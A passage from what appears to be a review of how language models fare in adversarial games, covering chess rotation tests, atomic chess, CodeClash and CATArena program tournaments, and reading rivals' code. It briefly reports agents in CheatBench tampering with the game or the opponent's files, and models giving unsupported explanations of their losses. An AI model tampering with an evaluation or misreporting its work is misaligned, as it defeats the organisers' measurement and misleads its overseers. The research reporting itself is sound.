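Wang and colleagues' Go adversary predicted its victim's replies by running the victim's own network. A language model facing an unknown opponent has to guess the replies, and its guesses are probably worse when the opponent plays strangely. XiangqiBench cannot measure this, because its defender always tries to play well. Most of the models' failures were ordinary defeats. In 81 of the endgames, the defender was threatening immediate checkmate. When the board was shown, 24% of attempts at these endgames ended after the model's first move because it had not stopped the threat.

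A software bug adds some uncertainty to the main results. The messages to the models always listed neither side as being in check, even when one was. The models could still detect a check from the board, but they might have played differently with correct messages.

### Turning the board round

An unfamiliar position can be as simple as a familiar one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions before and after changes that should not affect the evaluation. For example, rotating the board by 180 degrees does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. As in the free-stone test for gomoku, inconsistent answers reveal an error.

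The models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each evaluated 500 pairs of chess positions, with each pair made up of an original and its rotated version. Each model's two scores were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. Many answers wrongly classed the rotated position as illegal, and 818 of these included the false claim that one side had more than one king. Some of the original positions still allowed castling, so they were only approximately equal to their rotated versions, but Stockfish's scores for the two positions differed by no more than 0.8 of a pawn in any pair.

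Rotation was much harder for the models than having the same position described in ordinary sentences instead of chess notation. They gave similar scores to the sentences and the notation in 54% to 97% of cases. In 444 of the 500 positions, rotation put the white king on one of the two far rows, where it seldom stands in a normal game. The models may therefore have had trouble with the unusual position, the rearranged text, or both.

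Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions, such as boards with two white kings, and told them to reject any that broke the rules. DeepSeek Chat rejected 44.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96.0%. An opponent cannot create such a position through legal moves, but a faulty or malicious referee program could send one. An ordinary legality checker would catch these positions before they reached the model.

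In the test, the models gave evaluations instead of moves, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning might explain its high rejection rate, but it was less consistent than most of the other models when the colours or the left and right sides of the board were swapped.

*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tested models on 200 positions in which the best move under normal rules is a blunder under atomic rules. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the capturing piece and any neighbouring pieces except pawns. Reasoning helped, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under normal rules. Sometimes a model correctly worked out why a move was bad and then played it.

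That is a change of rules, not a strange move by an opponent, and the positions were chosen so that habitual moves would be bad. But the same mistake could occur in ordinary chess if an opponent set up a position where the usual reply was wrong.

These tests cover larger and more recent models than Balogh and Jelasity tested, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. None of the tests used an adversary to search for moves that would provoke illegal replies from the large models. A near-zero forfeit rate against a normal opponent, like GPT-5.5's in xiangqi, therefore doesn't show how a model would do against such an adversary. Ananda Kumar's card-game experiment doesn't show this either, because its language models played agents that had not trained to exploit them.

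### When the model writes the player

A model that plays by writing a program has to work out its strategy before the game, and the program then responds to whatever the opponent does. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) ran 1,680 tournaments in which eight models wrote programs for six games, including poker, Halite and a tank battle. Each tournament had 15 rounds, and between rounds the models could read the match records and revise their code.

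An invalid program loses the round, much as a crash does in most of the contests described earlier. The main results do not separate these losses from defeats in play, so they cannot show how often the programs failed. Between 10% and 16% of the commands the models ran while editing produced errors, but the next command usually worked. These figures reflect the models' skill with the tools more than the reliability of the finished programs.

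The models often tested their changes poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran matches or tests to check its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in only about a fifth, although the instructions had suggested such tests. Another language model judged from records of the work whether changes had been checked, and three of the researchers compared a sample of its judgements with their own.

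If an unusual opponent makes a model's program fail, the model has to find out what happened from the match records. Models often read only the first few lines of a record and gave a reason for the defeat that those lines could not support. In BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported explanations in 46% of rounds. After losing a round in any of the games, it won the next round less than a third of the time, compared with 71% overall. Part of that drop is expected, because a model loses more rounds to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again.

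Fu and colleagues count failures differently in the CATArena tournaments, which include gomoku, chess, bridge and poker. A failed program counts as a bad result in that round. Each model gets one score for its first program and another for its rate of improvement, the slope of a straight line fitted to its results over the rounds.

Suppose a model's programs win 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of their games over four rounds. The slope is 10 percentage points a round. If the third program fails and wins nothing, the slope falls to 4. But if the first program fails instead, the slope rises to 22, so the model appears to improve faster because it started with a broken program. One gomoku agent scored 0% in the first round and improved fastest in its group, though its first program may have been bad rather than broken.

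Some agents failed to produce a valid strategy when the rules changed, for example when the ranking of poker hands was reversed. Here too, the main results do not include a separate count of these failures.

### Reading the opponent's code

Reading an opponent's source code should make its weaknesses much easier to find. Yang and colleagues tested this with three models in Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Each model could read the code its opponent had used in the previous round.

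| Model | Rounds in which it read the code | Win rate | Change from the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that read the code least often gained the most, so reading it more often did not bring an advantage in this experiment. Because the three models played only each other and all had the same access, one model's gain had to be another's loss, and the experiment cannot show whether the code would help against an opponent without that access. In RevengeBench, where the opponents were fixed, every model won more often when it had the source code.

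Fu and colleagues compared two ways of revising gomoku programs after the first round. In one, a model saw the match records without its rivals' code, and in the other it saw both. The figures are average scores against all the programs:

| Model | First program | Revised from records | Revised from records and rivals' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.4% | 52.0% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek | 36.3% | 26.5% | 33.3% |
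| Doubao | 71.6% | 3.9% | 59.8% |
| Gemini | 22.5% | 79.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen | 83.3% | 81.4% | 61.8% |

Only Claude improved when it saw its rivals' code, and only Gemini improved without seeing it. The other four models got worse in both settings. The average score was 57.5% for the first programs, 48.5% for those revised from records, and 44.0% for those revised with rivals' code. Each model made only one revision in each setting, so the averages are too uncertain to show that seeing the code was harmful, but it clearly had no general benefit.

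*CheatBench* (2026) examines how some agents tamper with the game or their opponent's files instead of trying to outplay the opponent. An unusual move doesn't change the rules or the opponent's program, so it tests how that program plays, while tampering mainly tests whether the organisers have protected the files.

Reading rivals' code can also make programs more alike. In poker, Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own approaches after the first round and copied a competitor's. Copying a stronger program may improve a model's tournament results, but the model also copies any hidden weakness, so the same strange move could break several programs.
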